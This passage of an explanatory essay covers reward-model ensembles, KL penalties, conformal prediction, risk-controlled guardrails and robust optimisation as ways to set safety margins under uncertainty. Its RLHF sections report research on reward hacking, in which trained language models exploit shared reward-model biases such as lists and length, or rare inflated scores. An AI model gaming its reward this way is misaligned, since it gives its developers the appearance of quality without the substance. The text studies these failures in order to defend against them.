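In practice, developers can estimate the distribution with an ensemble, a set of reward models that score the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst-case rule), and the mean minus a tuned weight times the variance (the variance-penalty rule). All three follow from the formula. As β grows without bound, the adversary can no longer change the distribution, and the effective reward becomes the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can change the distribution without restriction,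 so only the lowest score counts. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula gives the variance penalty with a weight of 1/(2β).

Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 3 and a fifth gives it −1. The mean is 2.2, the lowest score is −1 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Effective reward from the full formula | Effective reward from the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.82 | 1.88 |
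| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At β = 0.25, the variance penalty puts the answer below the lowest of the five scores, and no weighted average of those scores could be that low. The normal approximation fails here because the scores are skewed.

### Does this remove the tuned number?

The paper presents 1/(2β) as a principled default for the variance weight that needs no separate tuning. But the choice of β can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and answer B has a mean of 2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

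| β | Effective reward of A | Effective reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.28 |
| 2.5 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 2.12 |

Training favours the safer answer A at β = 1 but the more uncertain answer B at β = 4. This may surprise a developer who raised β to make the model more cautious. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, but it also weakens the penalty for uncertainty. The practical effect is small here, since at β = 4 training multiplies B's probability relative to A's by only 1.04.

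The two effects are linked only because the paper uses one β for both the KL penalty and the adversary's cost. If the adversary's cost is cβ instead, which the paper allows, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2cβ), where c is a free constant. At β = 4, answer A wins if c is below 0.625 and B wins if it is above. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes methods that subtract γ times the variance in addition to the KL penalty, which gives their developers two separate coefficients to tune.

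Assuming an adversary is also a choice. The paper shows that averaging over the uncertainty in a Bayesian way instead leads to μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. An uncertainty model therefore implies caution only if someone decides to plan for unfavourable cases.

A small ensemble also gives only a rough estimate of the variance. With five reward models and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71%. For answer B at β = 1, an error of this size in either direction gives an effective reward from 0.48 to 2.07, so B might beat A after all. The paper suggests that a separately tuned weight may have worked in past experiments because it made up for poorly calibrated variances. It supports its own default of 1/(2β) with derivations and an illustration using ten scores, but reports no training run, so whether this default works better than a tuned weight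 is still unknown.

### Independent and shared errors in reward models

The earlier experiments on ensembles did involve training. Coste and colleagues used a set-up like Gao's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They made 25% of the preference labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network with different random seeds.

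With a single reward model, the researchers needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With an ensemble using the worst-case or variance-penalty rule, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered quality. The results also changed little across a wide range of variance weights. The ensembles therefore made tuning easier, although they still needed a small KL penalty to eliminate overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

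Their measurements of disagreement help explain why. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean score, which suggests that it was producing answers that only some of the reward models overrated. With the variance penalty, the increase was only about 20%.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles with varied pretraining did better than those that varied only in fine-tuning. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by the ensemble with varied pretraining beat the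 original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But some errors occurred in every member of an ensemble. On a task that rewarded helpful answers, about 8% of answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was for factual accuracy. A shared error raises μ without raising σ, so the penalty in μ − σ²/(2β) does not grow to offset the inflated score.

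Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't reduce the errors they share. Suppose each model overrates lists by 1 point and has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models reduces the random part to 0.45, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but the overrating stays at 1 point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the ensemble grows, the language model trained on it approaches the one that the ensemble's average bias would produce.

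The choice of judge may account for part of the difference between the two studies. Eisenstein's group found less overoptimisation when the judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models than when it was a separate language model. A developer who tunes β with a judge that shares the reward model's biases could set β too low.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

The KL penalty can also fail when almost all of the model's answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues studied reward errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They proved that if the rewards of a reference model's answers have a heavy upper tail, another model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

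As an invented example, suppose the probability that the reference model's answer gets a reward above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000, and such answers score 2,000 on average. A new model that gives them 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains about 10 points of average reward with a KL of 0.04. If it instead favours answers that score above 100,000, they need to appear only once in 20,000 answers for the same gain, and the KL falls to 0.0006.

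If the probability of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead, the tail would be light, and any new model that gained 10 points would have a KL of at least 7.6.

If the enormous scores are errors, the new model is no better than the reference. Adjusting β to hold the KL at a target doesn't solve this, because the model can meet the target exactly while exploiting the errors. Kwa and colleagues think true quality would probably end up close to the reference model's. But they prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound.

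Their tests of two open reward models were fairly reassuring. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked light-tailed, and only one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best result 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But independence probably doesn't hold in practice, as the bias towards lists illustrates, and the tests provide little evidence about other sources of reward. Developers can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail.

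### Alternatives to a uniform KL penalty

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the KL penalty with one based on how unusual an answer is. Its reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers that is meant to keep only what matters to human preferences. The researchers found that reward-hacked answers lay far from the original model's answers in this form, while normal answers stayed close. They therefore penalise this distance, which leaves the language model free to change its wording.

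The method also uses this distance to flag answers, doing so when the distance would be exceptional for the original model at a significance level of 1%. If the assumed normal distribution is right, about 1% of ordinary answers are flagged, so a clearly larger share suggests reward hacking, and developers can then stop training early. The method depends on the compressed form capturing the relevant differences, and someone still has to set the weight of the penalty.

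Standard robust optimisation maximises the reward in the worst plausible case. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the model's reward and the best reward achievable in the same case.

Suppose a reward model gives answer A 2 points and answer B 1 point, and its errors across the two answers may total up to 2 points. Standard robust optimisation chooses each answer half the time, because an adversary would reduce the score of whichever it chose more often. This even split ignores the evidence that A is better. The regret method chooses A 75% of the time. Its largest regret is 0.75 points, compared with 1 for always choosing A and 1.5 for the even split.

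In the experiments, the best gold score during training was 1.43 for the regret method, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation. Modelling uncertainty can therefore do worse than a simple method if the resulting plan is too cautious. The regret method has no explicit KL penalty, but developers must still set an error budget (2 points in the example). With a budget of 1 point or less, the method always chooses A, and with a very large budget it approaches an even split. One version adjusts the budget during training according to how far the model has moved, measured by KL divergence.

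### Safety limits on new patients

Experiments on language models rarely test directly whether a safety limit holds after conditions change. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran such a test for diabetes treatment in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They built a simulator in which a trained system recommends insulin doses and meals to simulated patients, who do not always follow the advice. The goal is to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Glucose below this range is a more urgent danger than glucose above it.

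The researchers tested eight algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, which maximise a reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. Two of them, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, adjust a penalty coefficient during training, as the robot's developers did. The tests covered three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, every algorithm trained on a single patient in simulations lasting one day. The researchers then tested the systems, without retraining, on nine new patients over seven days. The new patients differed in ways the systems could not observe directly, such as their sensitivity to insulin.

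On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time and had a clinical risk index below 5, the researchers' example targets. On the new patients, none of the seven met either target. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, including a drop from 85.3% to 75.2% for PPO-Lag, a loss of about two and a half hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

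This is good evidence that meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee safety in use, even when the training adjusts the penalty automatically. The study didn't include fixed penalties, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse. The researchers trained the system on one patient to represent a shortage of patient data. That is a severe test, and a system trained on many patients might have lost less.

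They then added a predictive shield, a program that checks the trained system's recommendations before the patient receives them. It works as follows:

1. Use the patient's recent records to fit a model of how that patient's glucose responds to food and insulin.
2. Take the insulin doses that the trained system considers most likely, and combine each with every possible meal size.
3. Predict the patient's glucose for each combination.
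4. Make a combination less likely if the prediction falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set below 180.

If glucose is below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends fast carbohydrates without using the model. Between 60 and 80, it pauses the predictive check because small errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

For type 2 patients with a pump, the shield raised time in range from 78.8% to 93.0% for PPO-Lag and from 81.5% to 95.1% for another algorithm, CPO. For type 1 patients, six of the eight algorithms gained 3 to 8 percentage points, and the other two hardly changed. For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range improved under all eight algorithms, but glucose became more variable under three of them, including PPO-Lag. The shield helped less when the underlying system was poor, because it mostly chooses among that system's suggestions.

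The researchers also tried a shield with fixed rules and no predictions, which often did worse than no shield at all. It responded to high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which started the cycle again. The predictive shield probably did better because it adapted to each patient, which the penalty could no longer do after training.

However, the shield uses a single prediction and a fixed safety margin instead of calculating the margin from an uncertainty model. The margin is the 10 units between the clinical limit of 70 and the threshold of 80. Kwon and colleagues prove that if, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction is never more than 10 units too high during the forecast, then a recommendation that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 with at least the same probability. The proof doesn't cover flagged recommendations, which the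 shield makes less likely but does not forbid.

How well α works therefore depends on how accurate the predictions are for each patient. In tests on simulated data, the typical error (root mean square) was 4.4 units over two hours. If errors are normally distributed around zero, about 1.2% of predictions are more than 10 units too high. For a patient whose errors are twice as large, the figure is 13% with the same 10-unit margin. The researchers warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and suggest that future versions model epistemic uncertainty explicitly.

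## What does a confidence threshold guarantee when the data change?

Unlike a penalty, which shapes a system during training, a confidence threshold applies to every case after release. The model answers if its confidence score reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. Developers can choose the threshold by eye from past results, or calculate it with a method that has a mathematical guarantee.

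### Trading answers for errors

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests and would get 800 of them right. If it answers them all, 20% of its answers are wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, it might answer 700 requests and get 56 wrong (8%). With a threshold of 0.9, it might answer 400 and get 12 wrong (3%). The error rate falls as the threshold rises, but the share of requests answered also falls, from 100% to 70% and then to 40%.

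How many requests the assistant must decline to reach a given accuracy depends on how well the score ranks its answers. A perfect score would rank all 800 correct answers above the 200 wrong ones, so the assistant could answer 80% of requests without an error. If it answered 90%, 100 of its 900 answers would be wrong, and its accuracy would be 89%. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) uses this perfect ranking as a benchmark and measures how far real models fall short of it.

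Better calibration does little to close the gap. Most recalibration methods stretch or compress the confidence scale but leave the cases in the same order, so at any answer rate the model answers the same cases as before. Temperature scaling, a common method, can swap a few cases, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) explains that this effect is limited. In Rabanser's test on small photographs from 100 categories, temperature scaling cut one network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008, but the accuracy gap, averaged over all answer rates, fell only from 8.6 to 8.5 percentage points. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap to 6.5 points, because the average ranks the cases differently.

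### A threshold from ten photographs

A developer who sets a threshold by eye runs the model on labelled cases that it did not train on and picks a value at which the errors look acceptable. Conformal prediction replaces the last step with a rule. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for models that assign a probability to each possible label:

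1. Collect n labelled cases that the model has not seen. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated miss rate. Call it q.
4. For each new case, list every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

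For example, suppose ten photographs of animals have scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.26, 0.33, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.85, and the developers tolerate a miss rate of 20%. The rank is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so q is the ninth score, 0.62, and the model lists every label with a probability of at least 0.38. If it gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.50 for "cat", 0.40 for "fox" and 0.10 for "dog", it lists "cat" and "fox".

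If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other ten, its score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the combined ranking. The list leaves out the correct label only if the new score ranks tenth or eleventh, so it contains the correct label with probability 9/11, or 82%. Without the rank correction that the tunnel robot's designers also used, a developer would probably have chosen the eighth score, 0.45, which covers only 8/11 of new photographs on average, or 73%. With 1,000 photographs, the two rules would give neighbouring scores, and their average coverage would differ by a tenth of a percentage point.

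The list is guaranteed to contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, which is true of independent draws from one distribution. The guarantee requires no other assumption about the data or the model. Angelopoulos and Bates note that it holds even if the scores are random noise, although the lists are then too long and arbitrary to be useful.

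The probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. A developer has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may cover fewer new cases than average. About 38% of thresholds set from ten photographs cover less than 80% of new cases, and 15% cover less than 70%. With more data, coverage varies less from one calibration set to another, but many thresholds still cover slightly less than the target, as in Long and colleagues' experiment.

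The guarantee is also an average over kinds of cases. Suppose the two photographs with the highest scores were the only ones taken at night. With q at 0.62, the list misses the correct label for one of the two night photographs and for none of the eight taken by day. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this simple score tends to give hard subgroups too little coverage and easy ones too much. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they have enough data, but they can't extend the guarantee to each individual input. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that any method that guarantees coverage for each individual input, for every possible distribution, must give prediction intervals of infinite average length.

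### Errors among the answers

A system that has to act on one answer can't use a list of several labels. It could act only when the list contains a single label, but the guarantee holds across all cases, not necessarily for those alone. If lists miss the correct label in 20% of all cases and the system acts in 40% of all cases, every miss could fall among the cases where it acts, and half of its actions would be wrong.

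*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from missing labels to other kinds of loss, such as giving a wrong answer. The developers choose the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers in the calibration set + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst result on the next case. With 100 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the rule allows at most four wrong answers, whereas a simple count would allow five. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected share of new cases with a wrong answer is then at most 5%.

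This limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those where the system abstains. If the system answers half the time, up to 10% of its answers can be wrong. Users usually care about errors among the answers they receive, and this rate is harder to control because it can rise when the threshold rises. Suppose a model gives ten answers and one is a confident error. If a stricter threshold removes six correct answers, the error rate rises from 10% to 25%. The proof behind the rule requires a loss that never rises with the threshold, so it does not cover this error rate.

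Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, works out what developers get if they ignore this problem and take the lowest threshold at which the calibration errors among answers are within the limit. This is essentially the by-eye method. It comes with a weaker guarantee, in which wrong answers may exceed the limit by up to

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1),

measured as a share of all cases. K is the furthest that the threshold can move, counted in places in the ranking, when one removes a single case from the data. If α is 10%, n is 999 and K averages 3, the excess is 0.54% of all cases. At an answer rate of 60%, this means that up to 10.9% of the answers could be wrong. K tends to be small if the score ranks cases well, and developers can estimate it by resampling their calibration data.

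### When the mix of inputs changes

All these guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Rabanser tested selective prediction on cases that don't, using photographs with increasing artificial corruption and cancer-detection tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, accuracy fell further below the ideal at the same answer rate. The ideal accounts for the model's higher overall error rate, so the growing gap means the confidence score also became worse at identifying errors. Rabanser describes the models as "over-confidently wrong". Raising the threshold then helps less than it did in testing, because more of the errors have scores above it.

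Tibshirani and colleagues show how to restore the conformal guarantee under covariate shift. Like the earlier correction for more frequent fog, their method gives each calibration case a weight

w(x) = density of input x in the new data / density of input x in the old data.

The threshold is then a quantile of the weighted scores. The method also assigns the new case's weight to an infinite score, because the case's true score is unknown and could be higher than any recorded score.

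If the share of night photographs rises from 20% to 40%, each of the two night photographs in the calibration set gets a weight of 2, and each of the eight daytime ones gets a weight of 0.75. These ten weights add up to 10, and a new night photograph adds 2, which makes 12. The threshold q has to cover 80% of this total, or 9.6. The scores up to 0.62 have a combined weight of only 8, so q rises to 0.85 and the model lists every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

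If the share of night photographs rises to 80% instead, each has a weight of 4. A new night photograph then accounts for 4/14, or 29%, of the total weight, more than the tolerated 20%. No recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the model has to list every label. This keeps the guarantee but makes the answer useless, which is reasonable with only two relevant photographs.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. They split the data at random 5,000 times and created a shift by resampling the test inputs. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value in 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true density ratio raised coverage to 90.8%.

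The results varied more from one split to the next, because uneven weights leave fewer cases to determine the threshold. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). For the ten photographs it gives 8 when the share of night photographs is 40%, and about 3 when it is 80%.

Developers rarely know the density ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled new inputs by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). In the wing experiment, two kinds of classifier both gave an average coverage of 91.0%, but each measurement had only five input variables. Estimating the ratio is much harder for genetic data, and presumably for images and text. One of the classifiers sometimes gave an input a probability of 1, which made the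 weight infinite, so the researchers limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99, which means that even this correction to the threshold relied on numbers set by hand.

Large weights also make it harder to get a guarantee for the one calibration set that a developer has. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the density ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and almost exactly 1 for the rest. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio are then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. The paper studies how to cap the ratio at a level that still allows a valid guarantee.

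### A guardrail that meets out-of-scope requests

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that weighting also works for label shift, using ratios of outcome frequencies instead of ratios of input densities. Priye, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of repair in *Available Guardrails* (2026) and compared it with a case of conditional shift.

The guardrail is a threshold on a score that predicts whether a model's output is correct. Precision is the share of given answers that are correct, and the target is 90%. A threshold passes if, at a true error rate of 10%, the chance of seeing as few errors as the calibration answers contain would be at most 10%. For a single threshold, 22 answers with no errors are enough, or 38 with one error. The procedure lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last one before the first failure. With at least 90% probability, the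 true precision at that threshold is at least 90%. This is stronger than the conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

Developers can ask for the same guarantee for every group, such as each tool that an AI agent can use, but this can require much more data. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answers a group needs for an 80% chance of passing, with the overall risk of a false certificate set at 5%. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 answers, and fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the limit, fifty groups need 13,407 each. If a group has too little data, the guardrail has to abstain for the whole group, even if the model's true error rate is within the limit.

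In the shift experiment, models sorted requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted. The requests came from the CLINC150 dataset, and some were out of scope, meaning that they fit none of the assistant's functions. Priye and colleagues tested each of five trained models on 30 random splits, with separate data for calibration and deployment, under eleven scenarios fixed in advance.

When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of traffic, the old threshold's precision fell to 0.753. About one answer in four was wrong, although the certificate had allowed at most one in ten. The researchers then tried two ways of adjusting the calibration data to the new mix:

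- **Exact reweighting** used the true change in the share of out-of-scope requests. It raised precision to 0.935, but the answer rate was only 0.455, so the assistant declined more than half of all requests.
- **Estimated reweighting** used a classifier to estimate the change, as developers would usually have to. The answer rate was higher, at 0.687, but precision reached only 0.867, which is still below the target.

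Part of the downside of exact reweighting probably comes from lost data. The researchers implemented it by discarding calibration cases at random until the rest matched the new mix. Out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the paper's ordinary evaluation data. Raising their share to 30% this way would mean discarding about 79% of the cases, and a smaller calibration set needs a stricter threshold to pass the same test. The stricter threshold may also be why precision ended up well above 0.90.

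The researchers simulated conditional shift by turning some confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. This could happen if a bank moved card replacements to another department. Customers would phrase their requests as before and the model would sort them the same way, but the calls would now go to the wrong department.

Reweighting can't fix this. The old and new inputs have the same distribution, so every density ratio equals 1 and the weighted threshold equals the old one. No other method that uses only inputs can fix it either. The requests, confidence scores and answer rate are identical before and after the change, so distinguishing a guardrail that still works from one that has failed requires labels.

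With new labels, the researchers could recalibrate after a small conditional shift, but the guardrail then answered roughly half as often as before. At a severity of 5%, precision returned to 0.913 and the answer rate fell to 0.517. At 10%, no threshold passed in any run, and the guardrail abstained from everything.

Monitoring was too slow to protect the users whose requests the assistant had already answered. The researchers' monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, correcting for the repeated checks. It detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A shift of this size is hard to see in a small sample because a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5% adds only 2.5 expected errors per 100 labelled answers, and chance alone commonly moves the count by 2 or more. Larger audits with fresh labels can detect smaller changes, but they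 cost more.

### Robots that can decline to act

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to simulated robot arms. The robot's control model uses camera images and a written instruction to propose the next movement. The system adds random noise to that movement to generate several candidates, then picks the best one. The candidates may all be unsafe, so a second, learned model predicts the risk that the chosen movement will press too hard on an object, and the robot does not act if that risk exceeds a threshold. The force limit for each object comes from expert demonstrations. When the robot always acted, 8.6% of its movements were unsafe.

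The target was for at most 5% of executed movements to be unsafe. Singh and colleagues repeatedly split their data into training, calibration and test sets, and counted how often the test result met the target. They report five scenarios, one without any shift.

| Conditions in use | Unsafe share of executed movements (median) | Splits that met the 5% target | Share of movements executed |
|---|---|---|---|
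| Same as in calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Temperature setting raised from 0.1 to 0.2 | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Five objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| A different set of ten tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Movement noise of 0.25 instead of at most 0.20 | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

In three of the four shifts, the median stayed below 5% and the robot declined more often, as it should. Exchangeability did not hold in any of the three, so the proof doesn't explain these encouraging results, and another shift of similar size might turn out differently. For instance, when Singh and colleagues omitted three of the original ten tasks from the risk predictor's training data, the median for one of those three, handling ketchup, was 9.4%.

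With extra noise, the robot exceeded the limit. It executed 84% of its movements, more than before the shift, although they had become more dangerous. To an operator watching the answer rate for signs of trouble, the robot would have seemed to be growing more capable. The median rose gradually, from 4.4% at a noise level of 0.20 to 5.4% at 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22 and 11.2% at 0.30. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating over a slightly wider range of noise than the robot will meet.

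Even without a shift, the threshold rule does not provide the guarantee stated in their theorem. The theorem limits the share of executed movements that are unsafe, but the rule limits unsafe executed movements as a share of all decisions, as in ordinary risk control. If the score carried no information about safety, the rule would let the robot execute about 55% of its movements. Of these, 8.6% would still be unsafe, but the rule would be satisfied because those unsafe movements would make up only 4.7% of all decisions.

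Something like this seems to have happened with two scores that need no extra model: the control model's confidence and the disagreement between candidate movements. Both tracked the amount of added noise almost perfectly but barely correlated with safety. They met the 5% target among executed movements in only 15% and 12% of splits, respectively. The learned predictor did much better because it ranked the movements by actual risk.

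A separate threshold for each task gave more even protection. With one threshold for all tasks, ketchup met the target in only 71% of splits. With separate thresholds, every task met it in at least 93%, but the share of executed movements fell from 80% to 74%. The permitted risk score ranged from 0.78 for cream cheese to 0.041 for ketchup. At a limit of 5%, each task needs at least 19 calibration decisions before the rule can allow any movement.

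### The same number with a condition attached

Singh and colleagues also compared their method with a threshold chosen on held-out data without a guarantee. Typical results were almost the same. With the held-out threshold and risk control, respectively, the robot executed 79% and 80% of its movements, and 3.4% and 3.1% of those executed were unsafe. However, the reported range for the unsafe share reached 14.3% with the held-out threshold, compared with 6.1% with risk control.

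The correction in the formula is too small to explain that difference. With 375 calibration decisions and a 5% limit, risk control allows 17 unsafe executed movements, and simple counting allows 18. The held-out threshold probably also differed in some other way, such as the amount of data used to set it. A developer who counted carefully over the same 375 decisions would usually get nearly the same threshold as the formula.

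Both methods also give the robot the same kind of setting. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies risk control to automatically designed controllers, calls this setting a "conservativeness parameter" and describes choosing the smallest value that passes the test. The value stays fixed while the system runs, unless the developers add a way to update it. They can also increase it to cover shifts in the data up to a stated size, but they have to choose that size.

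The formal method adds a written condition. For the robot, the calibration decisions and the new one must be exchangeable, and Singh and colleagues specify that this includes the noise level. An engineer who plans to raise the noise to 0.25 can therefore tell before the robot moves that the guarantee will no longer apply. A hand-set threshold with the same value would fail at the same noise level, but it has no such written condition. For weighted conformal prediction, the condition has two parts. Engineers can check for a change in the inputs using unlabelled data, but they need new labels to check whether the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes.

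## Does modelling the uncertainty remove the need to tune?

Defenders of tuned settings can point out that uncertainty models need tuning too. Someone has to choose the acceptable miss rate for a conformal threshold, and most other methods have several numbers to set. If developers choose those numbers by trial and error, an uncertainty model may only be a more complicated way to set a safety margin.

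### The budget in robust optimisation

Robust optimisation means finding a plan that works in every case within a set of possibilities. It needs no probabilities, but someone has to decide how large the set is. A planner who assumes that everything uncertain takes its worst value at once usually sacrifices a lot of performance. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) lets the planner choose a budget of uncertainty, Γ, which is the number of uncertain quantities that may take their worst values together.

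Suppose a plan includes x_j units of item j, each unit needs a_j of some resource on average and at most d_j more, and the planner has b of the resource. The plan must satisfy

Σ a_j·x_j + (sum of the Γ largest values of d_j·x_j) ≤ b.

For example, suppose an electric van has a 60 kWh battery and uses 2 kWh per delivery, give or take up to 0.5 kWh. If the deviations are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that n deliveries drain the battery is at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)). The operator can therefore choose what probability to tolerate and calculate Γ from it.

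| Planning assumption | Budget Γ | Deliveries per charge |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption | 0 | 30 |
| At most a 10% chance of running flat | 11.2 | 27 |
| At most a 1% chance | 15.5 | 26 |
| At most a 0.1% chance | 18.6 | 25 |
| Worst consumption at every delivery | 24 | 24 |

If the plan assumes average consumption, the battery runs out early on about half of all days. Reducing the allowed chance of this from 10% to 0.1% means two fewer deliveries per charge.

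The limit is cautious because it holds for every symmetric distribution. If consumption is spread evenly over its range, the risk stays below 1% even with 28 deliveries. An operator who tuned the number of deliveries in a realistic simulator would find this and make two more deliveries than the formula allows. But cold weather could raise consumption at every stop at once. The deviations would then no longer be independent, and the van would run out of charge after 24 deliveries under either plan.

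Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet describe a similar set that limits the combined size of the deviations to ρ. If the deviations are independent, a tolerated probability of ε requires ρ = √(−2 ln ε), which is 3.03 for 1%. For the van, this gives the same reserve as Γ = 15.5, about 7.7 kWh. The operator still has to choose the tolerated probability, but not the reserve.

### The radius in distributionally robust optimisation

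Distributionally robust optimisation protects a plan against every probability distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of the recorded data. Long and colleagues give a formula for a radius that is large enough to include the true distribution, with a chance of at most c that it is too small:

r = (1/m) × √(ln(2/c)/(2K)).

K is the number of recorded errors, and m is the lowest density of errors anywhere in their range. With 1,000 errors and c = 5%, the radius is 0.043/m. If the metre with the fewest errors contains 1% of them, the radius is 4.3 metres. If it contains 0.01%, the radius is about 430 metres, which is too large to be useful for a car.

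Developers rarely know m. Long and colleagues write that in practice people choose the radius by validation or treat it as a tunable parameter. The plan still protects against every distribution within a tuned radius, but the true distribution may lie outside it.

A tuned radius can still give better results than a guaranteed correction. In one simulation with exponentially distributed errors, the correct 90% threshold was 2.30. With 1,000 samples, a tuned radius gave an average threshold of 2.48, while the loosest of three conformal corrections gave 2.80. Long and colleagues could choose a suitable radius because they had generated the errors and knew the correct threshold. The radius had to be six times as large for exponential errors as for evenly spread ones, so a developer who didn't know the distribution could easily have chosen badly.

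### Eight metres for turning vehicles

The same researchers tested what happens when the data change, using recorded vehicle movements from the nuScenes driving dataset. They used a simple model that takes 2 seconds of a vehicle's movement and predicts its position 6 seconds later if its speed and direction stay the same. They then used conformal prediction to draw a circle around the predicted position that should contain the vehicle's actual position 90% of the time.

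The researchers calibrated the circle on 1,000 vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning vehicles, repeating this 1,000 times with new samples. The average radius was 20.3 metres, and the circle contained only 66.9% of the turning vehicles. They then set a shift budget of 8 metres, which assumes that no percentile of the prediction error moves by more than that. With this budget, a conformal method used a radius of 31.1 metres and covered 91.8% of the turning vehicles, and a distributionally robust method used 31.5 metres and covered 92.3%.

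The main text does not explain why the budget is 8 metres. Given the reported errors, that was too small, so the assumption behind the guarantee was false. The 90th percentile error was 20.2 metres for straight driving and 29.7 metres for turning, a difference of 9.5 metres. Adding 8 metres to the original radius would give 28.3 metres, which covers less than 90% of turning vehicles. The conformal method still reached its coverage target, but only because it added another 2.8 metres to allow for the limited number of calibration vehicles.

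Long and colleagues suggest that developers set the budget from prior knowledge or extra validation data, or vary it to study the trade-off. In their experiment with corrupted photographs, they chose one pair of budget numbers so that a method reached 90% coverage at the mildest corruption, which is ordinary tuning. Every fixed budget eventually failed as the corruption got stronger.

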